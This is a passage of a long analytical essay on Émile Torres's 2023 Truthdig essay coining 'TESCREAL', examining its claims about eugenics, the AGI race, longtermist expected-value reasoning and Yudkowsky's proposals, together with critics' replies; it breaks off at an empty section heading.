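# Émile P. Torres's Truthdig essay on TESCREAL: its argument, its spread and its critics

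## The essay, its author and the seven movements it names

TESCREAL is an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism, seven movements concerned with technology, reasoning and the future of humanity. The philosopher Émile P. Torres coined it in early 2023 while writing a paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Torres explained it to a general audience in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig on 15 June 2023. Torres argues in the essay that the seven movements amount to one worldview, and that this worldview explains why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system able to do most or all intellectual work at or above human level. Torres argues that it also explains why some people expect AGI to kill everyone.

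The online magazine Truthdig ran the essay as Part II of "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century: New Names, Old Ideas", a series that Torres curated. Torres assumes no prior knowledge, starts with how to pronounce TESCREAL ("tess-cree-all") and goes through it letter by letter. The essay presents the eugenics charge in condensed form, and much of the series' evidence about eugenics is in its other articles, including *A Short History of Eugenics*, which begins with Plato and ends with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

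### Torres and Gebru

Torres writes mainly about human extinction and used to belong to the movements the essay attacks. In an interview with Sirius (2023), *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres recalled meeting transhumanism in the mid-2000s and at first rejecting it, and their second published paper was a critique. They changed their mind because the technologies looked inevitable, so it seemed sensible to join the transhumanists and help the project go well. Torres went on to work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential, and wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the essay criticizes.

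Torres gave three reasons for leaving at *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a live Truthdig event with Gebru on 28 July 2023. One, which Torres called the most embarrassing, was that they began to read scholars who were not white men, and the techno-utopian vision came to look impoverished. Another was that the arguments for longtermism from population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how to value creating new people, turned out weaker than Torres had hoped. The last was the history of utopian movements that became violent. Many of them had combined a vision of paradise with a broadly utilitarian morality, in which good enough ends can justify terrible means, and Torres saw the same combination in longtermism.

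Torres mentions this past only near the end of the essay. It gives them first-hand knowledge of the people and texts involved, though not all of them. Torres told the same audience that they had never explored every corner of the community, and that once they started looking for racist, ableist and classist attitudes, they found them throughout it. Looking for such attitudes can show that they exist, but it is a poor way to learn how common they are.

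Gebru came to the subject through her work on algorithmic bias. Truthdig's page for the event lists her as a co-founder of Black in AI and as the founder, in 2021, of the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR). She told the audience that she had lost an earlier job for raising concerns about language models. Effective altruists had irritated her for more than a decade, but at first she could avoid them because people who talked about AI saving or ending the world were on the fringe of the field. By 2023 they were funding large parts of it. She approached Torres about a paper on how eugenic thought influences the pursuit of AGI, expecting to find undertones. Reading Ben Goertzel, a researcher who co-edited the first book on AGI, convinced her that the link was direct.

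### How the acronym arose

Long introductions of the people it discussed kept slowing the draft. At the event, Torres gave the example of Bostrom, who is a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, anticipates the Singularity, is close to Goertzel (the leading modern cosmist), has ties to the Rationalists and Effective Altruists, and helped found longtermism. Repeating all this for every figure in the paper was, in Torres's word, "unmanageable", and Gebru remembered that they could never get to their point. Torres therefore proposed taking the first letters of the movements' names, in roughly the order in which the movements appeared, and speaking of "the TESCREAL bundle".

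Torres introduced the acronym publicly in a Twitter thread on 13 March 2023, three months before the essay. Some newspapers and magazines had picked it up by June. The paper did not appear in the journal First Monday until April 2024, so for ten months the essay was the fullest statement many readers could consult. Torres writes "I coined the term", while DAIR's *TESCREAL* page credits both authors.

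The essay first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone linked to more than one of the movements. The second definition covers far more people, because someone can be linked to a movement without endorsing it.

### The seven movements

Torres calls **transhumanism** the backbone of the bundle and describes it as a plan to re-engineer the human species into a superior race of "posthumans". Humans would create or become these beings, which would have abilities such as immortality, very high intelligence, full control of their emotions or a bat's echolocation. According to Globaia's online digest of the First Monday paper, which gives rough dates for all seven movements, the biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in 1957 and the modern movement started in the late 1980s. Friendlier definitions leave out the superior race. In *The “TESCREAL”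 Bungle*, a reply to Torres and Gebru, the writer Ozy Brennan defines transhumanism as the belief that we should develop and use technologies that would give people very long lives, new senses or extraordinary mathematical skill. Both versions involve much the same technologies, but they differ over whether the aim is to give people new abilities or to replace the species. Torres's version has some support in Huxley, who wrote of humanity transcending itself "in its entirety".

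**Extropianism** was the first organized transhumanist movement. Max More and Tom Morrow founded its Extropy Institute around 1988, and the institute lasted until 2006. "Extropy" was coined as the opposite of entropy and means the limitless growth of intelligence, order and vitality. The essay lists Extropian values such as "perpetual progress" and "self-transformation", but omits the movement's libertarian belief that free markets and individuals, not governments, should steer the future. Torres grants that the movement is mostly defunct but keeps its letter in the acronym because of its influence on later movements. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the essay's main targets, were active Extropians in the 1990s.

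**Singularitarianism** is the belief that there will be a "Singularity", a moment when technology advances faster than humans can comprehend, and that it will help bring about utopia. In the most influential version, which Torres explained at the live event, a sufficiently intelligent AI system starts to improve itself, and each improvement makes it better at improving itself further, until it is as far above humans as humans are above cockroaches. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the leading popularizer, puts more weight on the accelerating rate of change in general. He published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and expects the Singularity in 2045. Torres told Sirius that they were skeptical of both versions.

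**Cosmism** is "transhumanism on steroids", as Torres puts it. Russian thinkers developed an earlier cosmism in the late nineteenth century, but Torres means the modern kind that Goertzel set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). Goertzel predicts that humans will merge with machines, upload their minds into computers, spread to the stars and eventually engineer space and time. He offers an indefinite lifespan to those who "choose to leave biology behind". Torres quotes this line, yet later accuses the bundle's leaders of wanting to impose their vision on the rest of humanity. Globaia lists Goertzel as cosmism's only leading figure, fewer than for any of the other six movements.

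**Rationalism**, with a capital R, is the community that grew up around LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and has little to do with the philosophy of Descartes. Torres derives it from the movements before it, on the reasoning that utopia will require very smart people to do very smart things, so one should learn to optimize one's smartness. The essay illustrates Rationalism with Yudkowsky's argument that it would be better to torture one person for 50 years than to let a sufficiently vast number of people each feel an eyelash in the eye, because a tiny harm, multiplied often enough, outweighs a terrible one. LessWrong describes its purpose more modestly, as improving human reasoning and decision-making. According to its welcome page, the people who run the site are mainly motivated by wanting powerful AI to turn out well. That is close to what Torres alleges, though it covers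 the staff and not everyone who reads or posts there.

Torres describes **Effective Altruism** (EA) as what happened when Rationalists turned to ethics. The movement presents itself as using evidence and calculation to do the most good with limited resources, and it began with global poverty. Its members compare ways of doing good by expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. One result was "earning to give", the advice to take a highly paid job and donate the surplus. Sam Bankman-Fried followed this advice into finance after a conversation with the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of EA, and then built the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When the essay appeared, he was awaiting trial for fraud. Torres's account of EA's origins looks doubtful, because the Rationalists influenced the movement but it was not simply their offshoot. MacAskill and his fellow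 philosopher Toby Ord built it at Oxford, and its Centre for Effective Altruism dates from around 2011. Even *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile article in the journal Radical Philosophy, describes an Oxford-based enterprise that started with modest funds and grew to direct more than $400 million a year.

**Longtermism** came out of EA, and Torres calls it the "galaxy brain" on top of the bundle. In Torres's account, longtermists reason that humanity could survive for another billion years on Earth and vastly longer in space. Bostrom estimates that there could be at least 10^58 future people if they can live as digital minds in computer simulations, compared with about 1.3 billion people in multidimensional poverty today. Longtermists conclude that anyone who wants to benefit as many people as possible should put the far future first, and above all make sure that those people come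 to exist. The idea took shape in the early 2010s, and the word dates from 2017.

Longtermists differ over how much of this they accept. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in 2019 that one may often ignore an action's effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, a claim as strong as any Torres attributes to them. The essay describes only this stronger form of longtermism. MacAskill's popular book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) makes a weaker claim, that improving the long-term future should be a key moral priority, which leaves room for other priorities.

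### Spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023, the day after Torres's thread. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. He wrote in TIME that AGI built under anything like current conditions would kill "literally everyone on Earth", and, as Torres reports, he endorsed military strikes on data centers even at the risk of nuclear war. Torres does not mention that Yudkowsky meant the strikes to enforce an international moratorium.

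In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took the opposite side. He put the chance of doom very low and called the development of AI a moral obligation to our children. For a while his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList".

The essay places these people on a spectrum from "doomers", who think AGI built soon would probably kill everyone, to accelerationists, who think the danger is small and want fast development with little regulation. The Future of Life Institute is in between. Gebru belonged to none of these groups. She and her colleagues answered the pause letter with a statement about harms already under way: synthetic text polluting the supply of information, companies exploiting the workers who label and filter data, and police arresting people misidentified by face recognition. Much of Torres's impatience with the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists comes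 from the view, shared with Gebru, that both sides were drawing attention away from such harms.

### The argument in four steps

Torres first claims that the seven movements form a single movement. In Torres's account, they share members, institutions and a vision of the future, and each grew out of earlier ones, so they resemble suburbs that have sprawled into one city. The essay dates the start of this combined movement to the late 1980s, while Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, dates it to the early 1990s.

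Torres next claims that the bundle has eugenic roots and that transhumanism passed eugenic attitudes on to the movements that followed it. In this view, transhumanism is itself a form of "liberal eugenics", which aims to improve human traits through technology and individual choice instead of state control over who has children.

Torres then argues that the bundle drives the race to build AGI. Torres concedes that Microsoft and Google want profit, but holds that ideology is "no less integral" to the explanation, because AGI is the most direct route to the utopia all seven movements imagine. Whether the movements influence these companies is a separate question from their ancestry, so this step neither depends on the second nor follows from it.

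The last point is the danger to people alive now. Torres argues that if trillions of future lives are at stake, almost any sacrifice of present people can look justified, and poverty or racism can look like a distraction. The accelerationists threaten living people in a different way, because they would rush out powerful technologies with hardly any rules.

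## The claim that the seven movements are one bundle with eugenic roots

### Why Torres groups them

In the Truthdig essay, Torres describes the movements as "a single entity extended across time", with each growing out of those before it. Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are variations on transhumanism, and the lineage then runs through Rationalism and Effective Altruism to longtermism. The claim of descent is weakest for Effective Altruism, which began separately at Oxford.

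The overlap among leading figures is easier to document. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel were all Extropians. At the live Truthdig event, Torres added that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for many years. Gebru said that people from the different movements go to the same conferences.

Torres's remaining reason for grouping the movements is that they share a vision in which advanced technology lets humans redesign themselves, stop dying, settle space and create trillions of new people. Bostrom's own writing supports this, at least for transhumanism and longtermism. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, he proposes to estimate "our chances of creating a posthuman world" by adding up the probabilities of the disasters that could prevent it and subtracting the total from one. By this measure, a humanity that never developed advanced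 technology would count as having suffered an existential disaster. Ord has since written that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy". Anyone who adopts this idea of existential risk unchanged therefore also adopts some transhumanism.

Not everyone in the later movements favors digital consciousness and space colonization. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Against TESCREALISM* (2023), gives the example of Brian Tomasik, who opposes both and mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering. The post responds to Torres's March thread and an article by the journalist Dave Troy, not to the essay, but Torres grouped the movements in the thread on much the same grounds. Bentham's Bulldog also objects to the method, arguing that a critic of democracy could invent "Demotism", meaning any ideology based on rule by the people, put fascism and communism under it, and then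 blame democracy for their crimes. This is a good objection to condemning one movement for the faults of another. It is a weaker objection to the grouping itself, because democrats and fascists did not share founders or offices, as some of the TESCREAL movements did.

### Doomers and accelerationists

Torres argues that doomers and accelerationists share a worldview, since both want the same technological utopia but disagree about how likely AGI is to destroy its makers first. Yudkowsky's career fits this account. His research institute started in 2000 with the mission of speeding up the development of artificial intelligence, and he became the most famous doomer only after he changed his mind about the danger.

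Torres extended the argument to a newer movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written soon after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The movement is largely the creation of Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos" and puts the probability of an AGI catastrophe at or near zero. He derives its goal from thermodynamics. In his view, life and intelligence arose because they are good at using up energy, and companies and markets are even better at it. He concludes that humanity should follow the "will of the universe" by building AGI and capturing the energy of its planet, then its star, then its galaxy.

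Longtermists want to maximize value, which many of them understand as total happiness, whereas Verdon wants to maximize the use of energy. Longtermists also want governments to regulate AGI, while most accelerationists are libertarians who think regulation would be useless or harmful. Torres considers these differences small. On an imagined map of ideologies five feet square, Torres places longtermism and accelerationism about an inch apart, and AI ethics, Gebru's field, about three feet away.

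Torres has good evidence that the two camps hope for similar things. Verdon has said that Effective Altruism and e/acc "align on quite a few things". He named his company Extropic and describes e/acc as containing "pinches of cosmism". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, called himself a doomer who is "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI.

Yudkowsky's and Verdon's camps have similar hopes for the distant future but disagree about what governments should do about AGI now. Yudkowsky wants a ban, while Verdon wants no regulation at all. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which would put Torres much closer to Yudkowsky than to Verdon on policy.

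At the live event, Gebru wondered whether the acronym should include e/acc, and Torres joked that it might need to get even clunkier. In the later article, Torres decided against a new letter, reasoning that doomers and accelerationists are both just variants of the TESCREAL movement. This is an odd reason, because Torres also calls Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism variants of transhumanism, yet each has its own letter. The acronym began as shorthand for the people in one paper, which probably explains its membership better than any principle does.

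Torres still counted e/acc as part of the bundle in May 2026, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*. Brennan told the same reporter that it felt dishonest to lump Andreessen in with the Rationalists. Brennan did concede some kinship between the camps: "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran." But Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, Brennan said, while many people who worry about AI safety think it could kill everyone or make humans immortal. That contrast is hard to reconcile with Brennan's 2024 article, which listed the belief that the future will soon get very strange among the assumptions Andreessen and Yudkowsky share. It is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's own prediction, which Torres quotes, that AI will help bring about interstellar travel.

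### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Torres defines the word in two ways, one much stricter than the other. The stricter definition covers people who endorse "most or all of this bundle", which means accepting at least four of the seven movements. The looser one covers anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies", so a link to two is enough, even without endorsement.

Bostrom meets both definitions. Transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and longtermism already make four, before counting his ties to the other movements.

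Andreessen is harder to place. He called himself a TESCREAList in his Twitter profile, but the profile also read "cyberpunk activist", so the label may not have been a considered statement of belief. He hopes that AI will greatly augment human intelligence, which sounds transhumanist, and Torres finds Extropian reasoning in his claim that slowing AI down will cause deaths. But he also names "existential risk" as an enemy, and nothing in the essay shows him endorsing Rationalism, Effective Altruism or longtermism. Even if he counts as a transhumanist and an Extropian, he would have to endorse two more movements to meet the first definition. He meets the second if resemblance counts as a link. Torres places him in "the TESCREAL neighborhood" but leaves him off the list of examples that follows the second definition.

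An effective altruist who pays for malaria nets and reads LessWrong has links to Effective Altruism and Rationalism. That makes them a TESCREAList by the second definition but far from one by the first, since they endorse at most two of the seven movements. They may have no interest in AGI and may find the idea of posthumans silly.

The wide definition makes the movement look large, but Torres's descriptions of what TESCREALists believe, such as their faith that technology will bring about a posthuman paradise, are only plausible for people who meet the narrow one. Even the essay's examples do not all meet it. Torres describes MacAskill as a co-founder of EA, a leading longtermist and an advocate of transhumanism, which covers three of the seven movements. Torres is more careful in the article on e/acc, conceding that Effective Altruism is "a broad tent" with many members who are not very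 interested in AGI or existential risk.

### Shared premises and individual beliefs

In a June 2024 reply, Brennan accepts much of this. Brennan argues that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can have their argument only because they agree that human minds are not special, that AI is one of the most important technologies for the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant listening to the two parties would notice that both believe in elections, the right to criticize those in charge, and equal laws. "Liberal democracy" would be a useful name for these shared beliefs, and "TESCREAL" can help a confused outsider in the same way.

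Brennan argues that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of each person taking part in it. An effective altruist can come to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism, and Brennan says this is not uncommon. Torres says the communities have "always overlapped considerably", but neither writer gives a number. A survey that asked effective altruists and Rationalists which of the seven movements they endorse could settle much of the disagreement, but neither cites one. *Against TESCREALISM* does cite a survey figure, that 72% of effective altruists belong to the left or center-left, but this doesn't show how much the movements overlap.

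Oliver Habryka, who revived LessWrong in 2017, made fun of the grouping in *The deep lore of Lighthaven with Oliver Habryka TBC episode*, a podcast recorded in 2024. He said he had never met a cosmist in about ten years of working in the field, though apparently he was "great friends with them". This is fair evidence that hardly anyone around him identifies as a cosmist, but cosmist ideas could still be common, because someone can look forward to mind uploading and space settlement without having heard the word.

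In the same conversation, Habryka said that the term was "trying to solve a real problem". He thinks there is a large, connected ecosystem with no convenient name, so he lists its parts: Rationalism, Effective Altruism, AI safety and existential risk. He rejects TESCREAL because he believes its purpose is to attack and ridicule people. His list does not include transhumanists, Extropians, singularitarians or cosmists, and it roughly matches the movements behind the acronym's last four letters, which are Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism.

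Gebru made a similar distinction at the live event. The "REAL" part, she said, "does not have to be transhumanist", although longtermists seemed very much like transhumanists to her. She suggested that all seven movements share a utilitarian drive to maximize something. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but pointed out that one can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist without being a utilitarian. Between them, they ruled out transhumanism and utilitarianism as beliefs every member must hold.

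The seven movements therefore seem to be related like members of a family, with many shared features but none that all of them must have. Historians can reasonably study movements together on that basis, but the resemblance doesn't justify inferring what someone believes about posthumans from their donations to an Effective Altruist charity.

### The eugenics argument

Eugenics is more prominent in the academic paper than in the essay. The paper's subtitle, as given on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is "Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence".

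Gebru and Torres first distinguish two waves of eugenics. According to a summary of the paper by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the first wave began with Francis Galton's work after Darwin and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters wanted to improve the "human stock" by making traits they valued more common and by preventing people they considered unfit from passing on their genes. This would have taken many generations. The second wave relies on genetic engineering and other biotechnology, which could in theory change people within a single generation. The summary dates this wave to the 1990s, while Torres described it at the live event as a response to the genetic engineering of the 1970s.

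In Torres's account, transhumanism connects the two waves. Some first-wave eugenicists asked why people who could produce the best possible humans shouldn't go further and create something beyond humanity. Torres's main example is Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Around 1990, the modern transhumanists combined the older aim of going beyond humanity with the newer methods. Torres concludes that transhumanism is a form of eugenics, and that "eugenic tendencies have rippled through" nearly all the other movements.

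This conclusion conflates three claims, about where the movements came from, what attitudes people in them hold now, and what the word "eugenics" covers. Each claim needs different evidence, and one could be wrong without the others being wrong.

Huxley's career is strong evidence for a historical link between eugenics and transhumanism. The link to Effective Altruism is much weaker. Bentham's Bulldog traces that movement to MacAskill, Ord and, further back, the philosopher Peter Singer, and denies that any of them is a eugenicist. Torres would dispute this in Singer's case, having told the live audience that Singer's 1980s book *Should the Baby Live?* "basically endorsed" infanticide for some disabled babies.

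Bentham's Bulldog's main objection is that descent from eugenics would prove nothing even if Torres established it. Having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather does not make someone a eugenicist. Bentham's Bulldog adds that the political philosopher John Rawls supported eugenics, and that this is no reason to discard every idea that stems from his work. This seems right, and it defeats any argument that ties people who buy malaria nets to eugenics only through Huxley. But Torres does not rely on ancestry alone. If eugenic attitudes are still common in these movements, or if transhumanism is itself a form of eugenics, the charge does not depend on Huxley.

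**Present attitudes.** Torres writes that several leading TESCREALists have worried that less intelligent people have more children than intelligent people do, but quotes only Bostrom. Bostrom writes that intellectual achievement seems to be linked to lower fertility in some places, and that if this continued for long enough, "we might evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species". Torres ends the quotation there, but the Wikipedia article *Nick Bostrom* quotes Bostrom as adding that natural evolution is much too slow for this to matter before other developments "will have made the issue moot".

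Leaving this out makes Bostrom look far more worried than he was. His paper concludes that the greatest existential risks of the next couple of centuries come from advanced technology. But he did list the fertility of less intelligent people as a possible threat to humanity's future, and first-wave eugenicists had worried about much the same thing.

The email is more damaging. By Torres's account, Bostrom wrote to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s that Black people were more stupid than white people, and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologized for the slur in early 2023, after Torres found the email, but Torres writes that Bostrom did not take back the claim about intelligence. In the apology, Bostrom did repudiate the email as a whole, but left it to others to debate whether genes play any part in differences between groups.

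Torres also has some evidence about other people. The essay cites a former effective altruist's report in Vox that the movement's leaders tested a scorecard for community members, which deducted points for an IQ below 120. The scorecard also deducted points for working on global poverty. At the live event, Torres said that a number of leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and intelligence.

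Most of this evidence concerns leaders. Torres argues that they matter most because the most influential figures often champion the most radical views. That is a fair reason to examine them, but their views are weak evidence of what everyone else believes. Some of the evidence shows a preoccupation with IQ more than eugenics. Ranking people by intelligence is unpleasant, but a eugenicist also wants to change who gets born or what traits they have.

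Torres told the live audience that transhumanism is "uncontroversially" a version of eugenics. That is too strong, because whether voluntary enhancement counts as eugenics depends on the definition. If eugenics means any deliberate attempt to improve human traits, transhumanism qualifies, but so does much of ordinary medicine. If it means trying to change the traits of future generations, it covers choosing embryos for intelligence, but not taking drugs to live to 200 or uploading one's own mind. If it requires the state to control who has children, "liberal eugenics" is not eugenics.

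Uploading also poses a difficulty for the claim. Torres regards posthumans as a new species that would replace ours, but Brennan suggested to Religion News Service that an upload with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences would still be Brennan. If so, uploading is more like a life-saving treatment than like breeding better people.

Gebru's view that the pursuit of AGI has a "direct link" to eugenics needs the broadest definition of eugenics of all. Her evidence was that Goertzel wants AGI to create posthumans "that are not even human". Building a new kind of mind does not involve selecting, breeding or altering any human being, though it may be a bad idea for other reasons, including the risk to people already alive.

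The most important question is whether voluntary enhancement would stay voluntary. Much of what people find abhorrent in first-wave eugenics is the coercion and the contempt for people judged unfit. Torres said at the event that there are "pretty good arguments" that a liberal eugenics program would restrict freedom in practice, but did not go through them there. The charge of eugenics would have much more force if those arguments succeeded, because parents who felt unable to refuse an enhancement for their children would not be choosing freely.

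## The claim that the bundle drives the AGI race and endangers people now

### Belief and money in the AI companies

In the Truthdig essay, Torres supports the claim that the bundle drives the AGI race mostly by listing who founded and funded AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who made his fortune from Skype and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, invested early in DeepMind, now owned by Google. Five years after DeepMind began, Elon Musk and Sam Altman joined Peter Thiel and other wealthy technologists to start OpenAI. Musk has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", and Altman has said that "galaxies are indeed at risk" if AGI goes wrong.

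Better evidence comes from Altman, whom Religion News Service quotes as saying that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Anthropic's ties to the bundle are closer. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, and many of them had links to Effective Altruism. Tallinn led the first big funding round, worth $124 million, and Anthropic also named Dustin Moskovitz, a major Effective Altruist donor, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt among the investors. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, according to Anthropic. Torres now calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company".

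The movements clearly had influence, but Tallinn's motives do not fit Torres's picture of people pursuing AGI to reach utopia. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, a spring 2023 interview, Tallinn said he invested because he was afraid of the technology. Yudkowsky had persuaded him of the danger over four hours in an airport restaurant in 2009. Tallinn hoped to "displace money that doesn't care" and steer the companies toward safety, but even while funding Anthropic he worried that "this is proliferation". He now thinks the plan failed. Torres can reply that fear for humanity's future is as much a part of the bundle as hope for it. But if funding AGI out of hope and funding it out of fear both count as evidence for the claim, it is hard to say what would count against it.

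Profit has also become a much stronger motive since the essay appeared, and people can pursue it without holding any view about posthumans. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion by January 2026. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter alone and its first quarterly profit. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that investors by then valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion.

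Belief probably explains how the race started better than why it continues. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and for years neither it nor DeepMind had an obvious way to make much money. But even pursuing AGI is weak evidence of ideology, because a machine that could do almost any intellectual work would be worth far more than one that could only translate or recognize faces.

Cases where belief and profit would lead a company to act differently can help show which is driving it. Semafor reported that Anthropic could have released its chatbot Claude much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. Belief explains that delay better than profit does. But Anthropic and the other laboratories Tallinn had funded did not sign his institute's letter calling for a pause. Anthropic said it never signs petitions, but Tallinn complained of a "dissonance" between the private worries of people at these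 companies and their public conduct.

Companies with no ties to the movements would be another good test. If they pursue AGI just as eagerly, the race no longer depends on the bundle, whatever started it. It would also help to know whether other investors would have replaced those tied to the movements. Tallinn has since written that Anthropic could have raised as much money without him, and Google had invested $300 million in the company by spring 2023. Brennan adds that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements, but this is little evidence about the founders, who chose the goal.

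At the live Truthdig event, Gebru suggested that Musk warns of an apocalypse whenever he cannot control a leading AI company, and then starts his own. If she is right, the desire for control is a motive separate from ideology. She also argued that longtermism appeals to billionaires because it asks them to save humanity instead of giving up their wealth or treating their workers better. In that case, money would help explain why the ideology spread, and money and ideology would not be rival causes.

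Torres's claim that the bundle is "no less integral" than profit is therefore plausible for the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, but doubtful as an account of the race in 2026.

### Bostrom's calculation

Torres's worry about living people starts from how much longtermists think is at stake. The essay illustrates it with a calculation from Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom takes an estimate that the future could contain 10^52 lives, nearly all of them digital, and gives it only a 1% chance of being correct. That still leaves 10^50 expected lives. He then asks what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". A billionth is 10^-9 and a percentage point is 10^-2, so the reduction is 10^-20. The expected value is:

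10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives

Bostrom instead writes that the reduction is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^11 × 10^9, or 10^20 lives. That is too low by a factor of ten billion. Torres quotes the sentence correctly, so the mistake is Bostrom's. Bostrom also expresses the same future as 10^54 years of life, but using that number would make the error larger. A missing "billionth" would still leave the figure off by a factor of ten, so he most likely miscounted the zeros.

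The mistake doesn't change his conclusion, since even 10^20 is more than ten billion times the number of people alive today. The conclusion doesn't depend on digital minds either. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom assumes only 10^16 future lives, all on Earth, and finds that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives.

One objection is that the calculation treats creating a new person as comparable to saving an existing one. Many people reject this, and doubts about it were among Torres's reasons for leaving longtermism. The calculation is also useless as a guide to action. With 10^50 expected lives at stake, a reduction in risk of just 10^-41 would count for as much as a billion deaths. Nobody could tell whether an action changes the risk by that much, or even whether it raises or lowers it. Killing a billion people would itself disrupt the world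 enough to change the risk by far more than 10^-41, probably for the worse. So the calculation does not recommend atrocities, but its result depends entirely on a guess about a tiny change in risk, and a fanatic could choose a guess that justifies one.

### Ends and means

Torres asks what would be "off the table" for someone protecting a future of astronomical value. *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, their 2023 follow-up in Truthdig, develops this argument with an example by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. The CIA tells the president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who took Bostrom's arithmetic literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. Torres describes Häggström as generally sympathetic to longtermism, so opponents are not the only ones who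 raise this objection.

Torres concedes that such worries were "merely hypothetical" when they first raised them, because no TESCREALists were calling for violence or for sacrificing living people. Torres argues that this changed in 2023. Some of their evidence comes from leaked notes of an AI safety workshop in Berkeley in late 2022, where someone proposed to "be Ted Kaczynski", the American terrorist who mailed bombs to scientists. The notes also contain the line "We kill all AI researchers". One of the suggestions ended in "lol", and Torres admits that it is unclear how serious the participants were. Such jokes are disturbing in a group that thinks everyone may soon die, but they are poor evidence that anyone was planning violence.

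Torres relies more heavily on Yudkowsky. In TIME, Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs. He argued that countries that joined the ban should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a nuclear-armed country that had not signed. He also wrote that diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". Torres is right that Yudkowsky accepted a risk of nuclear war.

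In notes he added over the next two days, Yudkowsky wrote that he meant conventional strikes and still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He also distinguished the lawful force that states use to enforce treaties from violence by individuals, which he did not endorse. In the follow-up, Torres acknowledges the point about nuclear first strikes but replies that it hardly matters if the result is a nuclear war anyway. That is a reasonable reply about the consequences, but it does not make Yudkowsky's proposal a call for terrorism.

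The essay's explanation of Yudkowsky's motives is less accurate. Torres writes that longtermists would regret the trillions of people never born more than the eight billion deaths, and that "this is why" Yudkowsky would risk nuclear war. But in the TIME article, Yudkowsky writes about people alive now, including his partner's young daughter, and never mentions trillions of future people or space colonies.

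Someone who cared only about living people could reach the same conclusion. Suppose they are certain that a data center will produce an AI that kills all eight billion of us, and that bombing it would prevent this but carry a 10% chance of a war that kills five billion. In expectation, the strike would save eight billion lives and kill 500 million people. If they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, however, the strike would save only 80 million lives in expectation, far fewer than the 500 million it would kill, and they could justify it only by giving enormous weight to future generations. Yudkowsky is close to certain of catastrophe, so he does not need longtermism to defend his proposal, but someone much less certain would.

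Yudkowsky's remark about survivors supports Torres better. A few days after the article came out, someone asked him on social media how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that there should be enough survivors to form "a viable reproductive population", because "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Torres notes that such a population might number 40,000 and concludes that Yudkowsky would let more than eight billion people die. Yudkowsky was stating the most deaths he would accept, not proposing a war on that scale, and he later deleted the post because he feared people would read it as a call for a nuclear first strike. Still, he answered a question about billions of deaths by saying what would keep space settlement possible, which is the kind of reasoning Torres warns about.

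### Making present harms look small

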